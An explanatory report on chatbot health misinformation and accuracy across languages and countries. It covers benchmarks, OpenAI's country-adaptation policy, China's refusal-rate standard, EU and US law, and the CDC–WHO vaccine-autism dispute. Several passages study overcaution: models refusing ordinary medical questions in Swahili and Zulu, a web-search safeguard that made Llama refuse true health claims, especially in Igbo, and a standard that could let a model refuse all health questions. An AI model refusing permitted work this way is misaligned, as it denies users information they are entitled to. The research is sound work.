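Chatbots often give poor answers on contested health topics even when language is not a factor. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes a February 2025 audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Two experts rated the chatbots' answers on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They considered 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

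#### True claims in 21 languages

Garg and Fetzer (2025) made the widest comparison of languages, in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* They took 1,975 claims about food and health that British or EU regulators had authorised, translated them into 20 other languages, and asked seven models whether the evidence supported each one. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and four smaller open-weight models.

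Average accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. The models therefore wrongly rejected about 3% of the claims in English and 11% in Persian. Accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is less like that of English.

All of these claims were true, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The lower score in Persian might mean that the models were more likely to reject any claim in Persian, which would help when a claim was false. Testing this would have required false claims in the same languages.

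Garg and Fetzer tested 9,088 true and false claims in English, and the models did much worse. The best got about 28% wrong and the worst about 44%. The models were most accurate on COVID-19 and least accurate on general health topics and sentences from scientific abstracts. Garg and Fetzer suggest that developers had tuned their models heavily on COVID-19 myths. If so, a multilingual test confined to COVID-19 would overstate the models' accuracy on other diseases.

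#### Nine languages and 14 models

*HealMed* (2026) tests more recent models and uses better translations. It contains 1,000 medical questions and reasoning tasks in each of nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. The researchers compared average accuracy in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese with accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

The gap was between 1.9 and 5.5 points for the five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash. Other models often had much larger gaps, such as 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B. The three models trained specially for medicine still had gaps of 14 to 21 points.

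Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English and 29 points lower in Zulu. In Thai it was only 6 points lower, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese. A Zulu speaker who could afford only a weaker model, rather than one of the best, would therefore lose much more accuracy than a German speaker would.

The experts' corrections to the machine translations changed measured accuracy by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. These changes are as large as the entire gap for the best models, so researchers who relied on uncorrected machine translation could easily miss such a gap or find one that didn't exist.

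Garg and Fetzer produced all their non-English claims by machine translation. They checked the translations by translating them back into English, and the results closely resembled the originals. However, this check can miss a wrong medical term if the software makes the same mistake in both directions.

For open-ended questions, another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness and safety. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the other three. Across the ten models tested this way, 10% of answers in English scored below 3, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Most of the problems in Zulu were with medical terms and fluency. Nearly a third of the Zulu answers were partly or wholly in the wrong language.

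#### Admitting uncertainty

A chatbot that doesn't know the answer to a medical question should say so. In one part of *CLINIC*, researchers told models to decline if they were unsure. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini avoided wrong answers by declining 91% of the time in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, but only 25% of the time in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 91% to 84%.

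Another set of questions concerned drugs that regulators approved only in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini declined to answer about 90% or more of the time in all three language groups. A higher refusal rate is good for these questions but bad for ordinary ones, so a combined rate would be meaningless.

#### English sources behind other languages

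An AI model may answer a question in one language using information from sources in another. *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A* (Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues, 2025) compared health articles in the English, German, Italian, Turkish and Chinese editions of Wikipedia, a common source of training text. The English articles contained far more information. Only 34% of their facts also appeared in the Turkish versions, 23% in the German ones and 7% in the Chinese ones.

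The researchers then asked Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next-80B and Aya Expanse 32B health questions, and used software to score how well each answer agreed with the matching passage in each Wikipedia edition. When the question was in Turkish, Llama's answers scored 27 against Turkish Wikipedia and 31 against English Wikipedia. For all three models and all four languages, answers agreed more with the English passage, though for Llama in German the difference was less than half a point.

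The method may explain part of that, because the scoring software works in English and the researchers had to translate text in other languages first. They also measured agreement with Wikipedia, not medical correctness.

If models do rely on English sources, this could help or harm users. Someone who asks in Turkish about the symptoms of diabetes may get a better answer than Turkish sources alone would support. But vaccination schedules and drug availability differ between countries, so an answer drawn from American or British pages may be wrong for a patient in Ankara.

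Developers can change this by supplying a model with local text. When Schlicht and colleagues gave Llama the relevant passage from Turkish Wikipedia, its agreement with that passage rose from 17 to 79. This is partly because the model could repeat the passage, so the passage's quality matters a great deal.

Local sources can also make answers worse. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, audited ten leading chatbots in seven languages for the company NewsGuard and found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. They blame low-quality sources and state propaganda in Russian and Chinese. The audit covered news rather than health, and its headline failure rate of over 50% in those two languages counts declining to answer the same as repeating a false claim.

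### Refusing ordinary medical questions

Outright refusals of ordinary medical questions have become very rare in leading models. *HealMed* tested four models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each language, and counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information.

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | All nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.44% |
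| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o refused 16 of 3,600 questions, and 14 of the 16 were in Swahili or Zulu. The numbers are small, but chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result. GPT-5.4 refused only two questions, one in Portuguese and one in Japanese, so the gap for Swahili and Zulu speakers seems to have closed.

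These rates are far below the worst that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found for South Asian languages, mostly in weaker models. A Zulu speaker using a current commercial chatbot is much more likely to get a poor answer than a refusal.

The questions in HealMed were fairly straightforward. They came from existing collections of medical questions and were not designed to resemble requests for misinformation. The test therefore provides little evidence about questions that do resemble such requests, which models are more likely to refuse wrongly.

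Safeguards against false claims can also make a model refuse requests based on true ones. Khan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 search the web for evidence before writing an article. The model then wrote far fewer false articles in every language, but it also refused many of the 400 requests based on true claims, almost all of which it had accepted without the search. When the search found nothing clear, the model tended to treat the claim as false.

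The effect was uneven because the web contains more about some countries, and in some languages, than others. The checks were usually most accurate when a claim was in the language of the country it was about, as with Nepali claims about Nepal, but they were consistently poor in Igbo. Such a system could therefore make it harder to publish a true warning in Igbo about an outbreak in Nigeria than a similar warning in English about the United States. On platforms, having few fact-checkers in a country usually meant that false posts stayed up, whereas a lack of evidence in these systems can also block true ones.

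### What developers report

Academic tests usually lag behind the models people are using. Developers publish some of their own pre-release results in documents called system cards.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and had one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model. Overall results like these are reassuring about the average user, but they can hide a large gap between languages if most of the test is in English. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful requests are in English and 10 are in Swahili. A model that refused every English request but only half of the Swahili ones would still refuse 95% of the requests.

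Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as intended, doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Those settings include languages that a test doesn't cover.

Separate figures for each language would help, but they could still obscure a gap in health disinformation if they combined every type of harm. A model might refuse to help with weapons equally well in English and Swahili but write false vaccine claims more readily in Swahili. To measure that gap, a developer would have to report how often the model refuses to write false health claims in each language, and how often it wrongly refuses similarly worded medical questions.

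## When AI developers treat countries differently on purpose

Language gaps are mostly unintended, but a developer can choose to treat users in one country differently, usually because of that country's laws. The developer can withhold a feature, add instructions or a filter for that country, train a separate version, or leave the decision to businesses that build on its model.

Most of these measures depend on knowing where the user is. A company can estimate this from an internet address, but travellers and people using a VPN, which routes traffic through another location, may appear to be in the wrong country. Stanusch and colleagues deliberately did something similar by giving their Copilot tests a Dutch internet address. A billing address or account setting is more stable but may be out of date.

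Small errors in locating users can matter a lot when a small country has large neighbours. Suppose a developer has 5 million users in the small country and 80 million in a neighbouring one, and it locates 99% of the users in each country correctly. If every error puts a user on the wrong side of that border, a rule for the small country applies to 4.95 million users there and 800,000 in the neighbouring country, who make up about 14% of the people affected.

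Guessing the country from the language of the request would be worse, because the developer would end up treating people differently by language instead of by country. A rule meant for Italy would affect an Italian speaker in Chicago but not an English speaker in Rome.

### Withholding a feature

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users give ChatGPT access to their medical records and fitness data. At first, OpenAI offered it to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) notes that local regulations in the excluded countries require additional compliance measures.

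OpenAI planned to open the feature to all users within weeks. But the wider release in July covered only adults in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Canadians and Brazilians, who had been eligible for the January waiting list, were now left out along with Europeans.

OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* explains that users also had to sign in to an American healthcare provider to link their medical records. This check depends on where a person has been a patient, so a VPN wouldn't help a German whose records are all in Germany.

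ChatGPT Health's differences between jurisdictions are well documented, but they don't involve refusals. People can ask ChatGPT health questions without connecting any data, and OpenAI says more than 300 million do so every week. Someone in Paris can still ask whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, but ChatGPT can't look up that person's medicines and has to rely on what they mention.

Withholding the feature may also weaken the privacy it was meant to protect. OpenAI doesn't train its models on conversations that use connected records, whatever the user's settings. If a Parisian pastes blood test results into an ordinary chat, OpenAI may use the conversation for training unless the user has turned that setting off. European privacy law still applies to the chat, but the feature's extra safeguards don't.

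### Instructions and filters for one country

A developer can use one model for everyone but add hidden instructions for users in a particular country, such as a list of subjects that local law restricts, or switch on a filter there. Both are cheaper than training a new model, and the developer can change them within hours.

Under OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything it adds.

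The policy doesn't mention health misinformation, but it clearly applies to it. If a government banned saying that a certain herbal remedy doesn't cure cancer, ChatGPT could leave that fact out and tell the user it had done so, but it could not claim that the remedy works.

The notice also makes this kind of gap easier to measure than most. Testers can send the same question from two countries and count the notices, whereas an unexplained refusal could have many causes. But testers can use this method only if the government allows the notice.

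Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI plans to follow this approach in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI would keep the global version of ChatGPT available there, change it where Emirati law prohibits content, and show users a notice when a restriction applies. Semafor gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might receive such a notice.

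A restriction like that could unintentionally affect health answers. Questions about preventing HIV use many of the same words as questions about gay relationships, so a keyword filter might block both. Most people in the Emirates come from abroad, so the filter would also have to work in Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam and other languages besides Arabic. If it worked best in Arabic and English, the rule would be enforced unevenly across languages within the country.

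### A separate version

Governments often want more than a translated interface. OpenAI says governments ask for "sovereign AI" that they can build with the company, since few countries can develop a leading model themselves. OpenAI has been testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum, and Semafor reports talks between OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, about a specialised version for the UAE. One person who worked on the UAE project told Semafor that the government hopes the chatbot will follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

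A developer that makes a separate version for a country may not need to locate its users. People get that version through, for example, a school account, so an Estonian student who goes to Finland for a week would presumably keep the Estonian version.

A developer that retrains the model to make this version also has to maintain it. One update to a shared model can fix a weakness for every user, but with a separate model the developer has to repeat the fix and run new tests. Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others, as the experiments with refusals in European languages showed. A version trained to be cautious about politics might become too cautious about medicine.

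### Leaving the choice to a business

Many people use AI models through products that other organisations build. These organisations choose the sources, write the instructions and can add their own filters. The model's developer may know which business is paying but not where each user lives.

OpenAI's promises about notices and the balance of facts cover products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. A pharmacy chain that builds a chatbot on the same model must follow OpenAI's other rules, but it hasn't promised to explain every legally required omission.

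The US government's chatbot shows how much the organisation in charge can change a chatbot. The White House launched it at America.gov on 29 September 2026, and it answers from official government sources. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped develop it.

On its first day, the US government's new AI chatbot contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions but still rebutted some of Trump's other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Some speculated that the administration had interfered. Whatever the cause, the change came too quickly for anyone to have trained a new model, so someone probably changed the instructions, the sources or a filter.

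### China's minimum and maximum refusal rates

China has a national standard with numerical targets for refusals, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* notes that it is "recommended" and therefore not legally binding. Companies still have a reason to meet it, because it supports the government's registration of AI services that can influence public opinion.

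Under the standard, a developer writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Both sets must cover every language the service supports. Testers then draw at least 300 questions from each set and check the refusal rates:

- **Questions the model should refuse:** at least 95%.
- **Questions the model should answer:** no more than 5%.

The second limit guards against false refusals.

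It is unclear how far these tests cover health. The questions that a model is expected to refuse must cover 17 risks, including the "dissemination of false and harmful information". An invented vaccine statistic would presumably qualify, but the standard doesn't mention vaccines or medicine under that heading.

The standard requires the questions that a model should answer to include some on health. However, it lists health with gender, age and occupation, all of which also appear in its section on discrimination. The requirement may therefore refer to questions about people with an illness or disability rather than questions about treatment.

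Even if both lists do cover medical questions, a model could pass while failing every one of them. Each subject needs only 20 questions, which is 4% of a set of 500. A sample of 300 would then contain about 12:

- A model that complied with all 12 requests for false and harmful information but refused the other 288 questions would have a refusal rate of 96%, which passes.
- A model that refused all 12 health questions but answered the other 288 would have a refusal rate of 4%, which also passes.

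A developer can include more health questions than the minimum. A separate test requires at least 90% of the model's answers to be free of all 31 risks in the standard, but that threshold could still allow the same problem. The 95% and 5% limits don't apply to each language separately, so good results in Chinese could hide poor ones in a less common language.

The standard is stricter about services that provide medical information, which need safeguards suited to the risk. One listed risk is content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". Those two tests can conflict, since many people believe things about diet and medicine that scientists reject.

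If a specialised chatbot, such as one for legal work, doesn't cover a subject on the list of questions to answer, the developer can leave that subject out but must add it to the questions the model should refuse. If that subject is health, refusing every health question could count as correct behaviour. All of these are written requirements, so they don't show how often Chinese chatbots actually refuse health requests.

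### Two laws in the European Union

The EU has no comparable target. Two EU laws are relevant to chatbots, but neither clearly covers false health information that a chatbot writes on request.

The Digital Services Act regulates online services that carry other people's content. It defines content moderation as action against illegal or rule-breaking information "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users. A chatbot's answer comes from the model, so it doesn't fit this definition well. The AI Act covers AI systems and the models behind them, but Stanusch and colleagues argue that it doesn't address content moderation, freedom of expression or harms from information.

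Suppose a user in Spain asks a chatbot to write a post claiming that the measles vaccine causes infertility, then publishes it on Facebook. The Digital Services Act applies to how Facebook handles the post, but it is much less clear how the law applies to the chatbot that wrote it.

The answer changes if the chatbot is part of a very large search engine, as Copilot is in Microsoft's Bing. The Act requires search engines and platforms that the European Commission has designated as having more than 45 million EU users to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include negative effects on public health. The Commission's April 2024 election guidelines named AI-generated content as a source of such risks.

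A company could therefore have a legal duty to consider health misinformation when it puts a model in a search engine, and a weaker or less certain duty when it offers the same model in an app. Two people in the same city, writing in the same language, might get different treatment because they used different products.

### American states

In the United States, some of the relevant rules differ by state. KFF's *Different State Regulatory Approaches Reflect Open Questions About AI Mental Health Tools* (2026) describes two broad approaches. Some state laws and pending bills restrict AI from providing therapy or being advertised as therapy, while others focus on data protection, disclosure and patients' consent.

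These laws could make a chatbot decline a request in one state that it would accept in another. The request would be for a service, such as a course of therapy for depression, rather than for a false claim about depression. Developers may also apply the strictest state's rule nationwide to avoid locating users. One state's law would then affect people in the other 49, and a comparison between states would show no gap.

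Permissions can also differ between states. Suppose one state lets an AI prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit and the state next door doesn't. A patient in a border town could get a prescription from the AI while a neighbour a few streets away could not.

Such a permission would concern what an AI may do and would not directly affect what a chatbot may say about acne. People in both states could still ask a chatbot about the same creams.

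### When the CDC and the WHO disagree

A developer that wants to follow official health advice has a harder problem when authorities contradict each other. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The earlier version stated that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", as quoted in CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

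CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* now describes the sentence "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do. The sentence remains as a heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, according to a footnote.

Three weeks after the change, the WHO published the opposite conclusion. According to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, the WHO's vaccine safety committee considered 31 studies and found that the available evidence showed no causal association between vaccines and autism. WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025) notes that the committee had reached similar conclusions several times between 2002 and 2012.

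Much of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. The CDC's best argument concerns vaccines with few direct studies. Its page cites a 2012 review that found the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines inadequate to accept or reject a link with autism. But a lack of studies isn't evidence of a link. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the CDC acknowledges that reviews found no association and rated the strength of evidence as high, but it criticises the underlying studies.

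No study can rule out every small effect. Suppose a study finds the same rate of autism in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, with a margin of error of 5% either way. It rules out a 10% increase in risk but not a 2% increase. A study with a 1% margin would rule out the 2% increase but not a 0.5% increase. By the page's standard, the CDC could never say that anything doesn't cause autism. The WHO instead asks where the evidence points, which is close to the National Academies committee's test for misinformation.

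#### What a chatbot should do with each request

The two positions lead to different answers for some requests but not for others:

| Request | Following the WHO | Following the CDC's page |
|---|---|---|
| A post stating that vaccines cause autism | Refuse: the claim is false | Refuse: the page doesn't claim this either |
| A post stating that a link remains an open question | Refuse or correct: the claim is misleading | Write it |
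| Whether vaccines cause autism | No, on the available evidence | Not ruled out |
| What the CDC's page states | Report it accurately | Report it accurately |

So even a developer that followed the CDC would have no basis for writing the most familiar version of the claim. The difference would appear in responses to milder requests and ordinary questions. These are harder to test because graders have to judge how an answer is worded as well as whether the model refused.

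The test of six chatbots described earlier took place about a week after the CDC changed its page, and "vaccines cause autism" was one of the six claims tested. ChatGPT and Claude still wrote none of the false texts. But the test used the strong form of the claim, and developers had trained the models before the page changed, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot would treat the weaker claim that a link remains an open question.

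America.gov is more exposed to the change because it uses official sources, including the CDC. Models tend to follow the text they receive, as Schlicht and colleagues found when they gave Llama passages from Turkish Wikipedia. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), a physician asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong. Asking Gemini and Grok the same questions directly could help separate the effect of the government's sources from the models' own errors.

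#### Authorities within one country

Following "the national authority" is difficult even for users in the United States. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) found that many paediatricians no longer felt they could send families to the CDC and some were creating their own guidance. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that President Trump had ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. By August 2026, research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had produced no evidence of a link.

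The autism scientist Alycia Halladay told KRDO that administrators at the health department had supplied the new text and that no CDC scientists had vetted it. She said the UK, Canada, Mexico and peer countries in Europe still held that vaccines do not cause autism. A chatbot that followed each user's government would therefore give parents in San Diego and Tijuana different answers about the same vaccine.

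### One worldwide standard or local answers

OpenAI's rule that adaptation can't change the facts commits it to one standard. The San Diego example shows the appeal of this, because a vaccine has the same effects on both sides of a border. A single standard also makes it harder for a government to order a convenient falsehood, and it lets testers in any country check the answers against the same evidence.

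A developer that applies one standard everywhere must still choose whose judgement to follow. During the pandemic, Meta relied on both the WHO and the CDC to identify false claims. If a developer had made the CDC its only authority worldwide, a US government decision would have changed answers in Nairobi and Jakarta. Following several bodies, or the weight of published studies, would limit the damage when one body changes its position for poor reasons. It could also slow the developer's response when one body recognises a real danger before the others.

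The governments that ask OpenAI for sovereign systems argue for local adaptation. Their reasons range from school curricula in Estonia to the political hopes that Semafor reports in the UAE. In the debate over Meta's COVID-19 rule, the Oversight Board also argued for local adaptation, because the same false claim can be much more dangerous in countries where few people have been vaccinated.

Some health answers should be local. A parent in Copenhagen who asks which vaccines are due at three months needs the Danish schedule, not the American one. Answers about emergency numbers and prescription requirements should also be local.

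A developer can treat countries differently and still give the same answer everywhere on whether a vaccine causes autism. The difficult cases are those where the facts are the same but the danger differs. For example, a chatbot might reasonably add a stronger warning about measles during a local outbreak. That would change the answer's emphasis, and it is somewhat unclear how much change OpenAI's promise to preserve the "balance of facts" would allow.

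### Testing for a difference between countries

The documented differences between countries and states concern features and therapy. They don't show whether a chatbot refuses the same false health request more often in one country than in another, and neither do the language studies. The Copilot audit mostly kept the user's apparent country the same, and Khan and colleagues changed the country in the claim rather than the user's country.

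A direct test would keep the language fixed and change the user's location. Researchers could send the same 1,000 requests in Spanish from accounts in Madrid and accounts in Mexico City, using the same product on the same day, and compare the two replies to each request.

Suppose the chatbot refuses 30 requests only in Madrid and 10 only in Mexico City, and treats the other 960 alike. The jurisdiction gap is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of:

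1.96 × √(30 + 10 − 20² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points.

A 2-point gap would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance. If the researchers used different requests in each city and refusal rates were around 95%, the margin of error would be about 2 points, so they couldn't rule out chance.

They should also send the full set twice from Madrid. Chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next, and companies often give different users different versions of a product. If the answers from two Madrid accounts differed as much as those from Madrid and Mexico City, the user's country would probably not be the cause.
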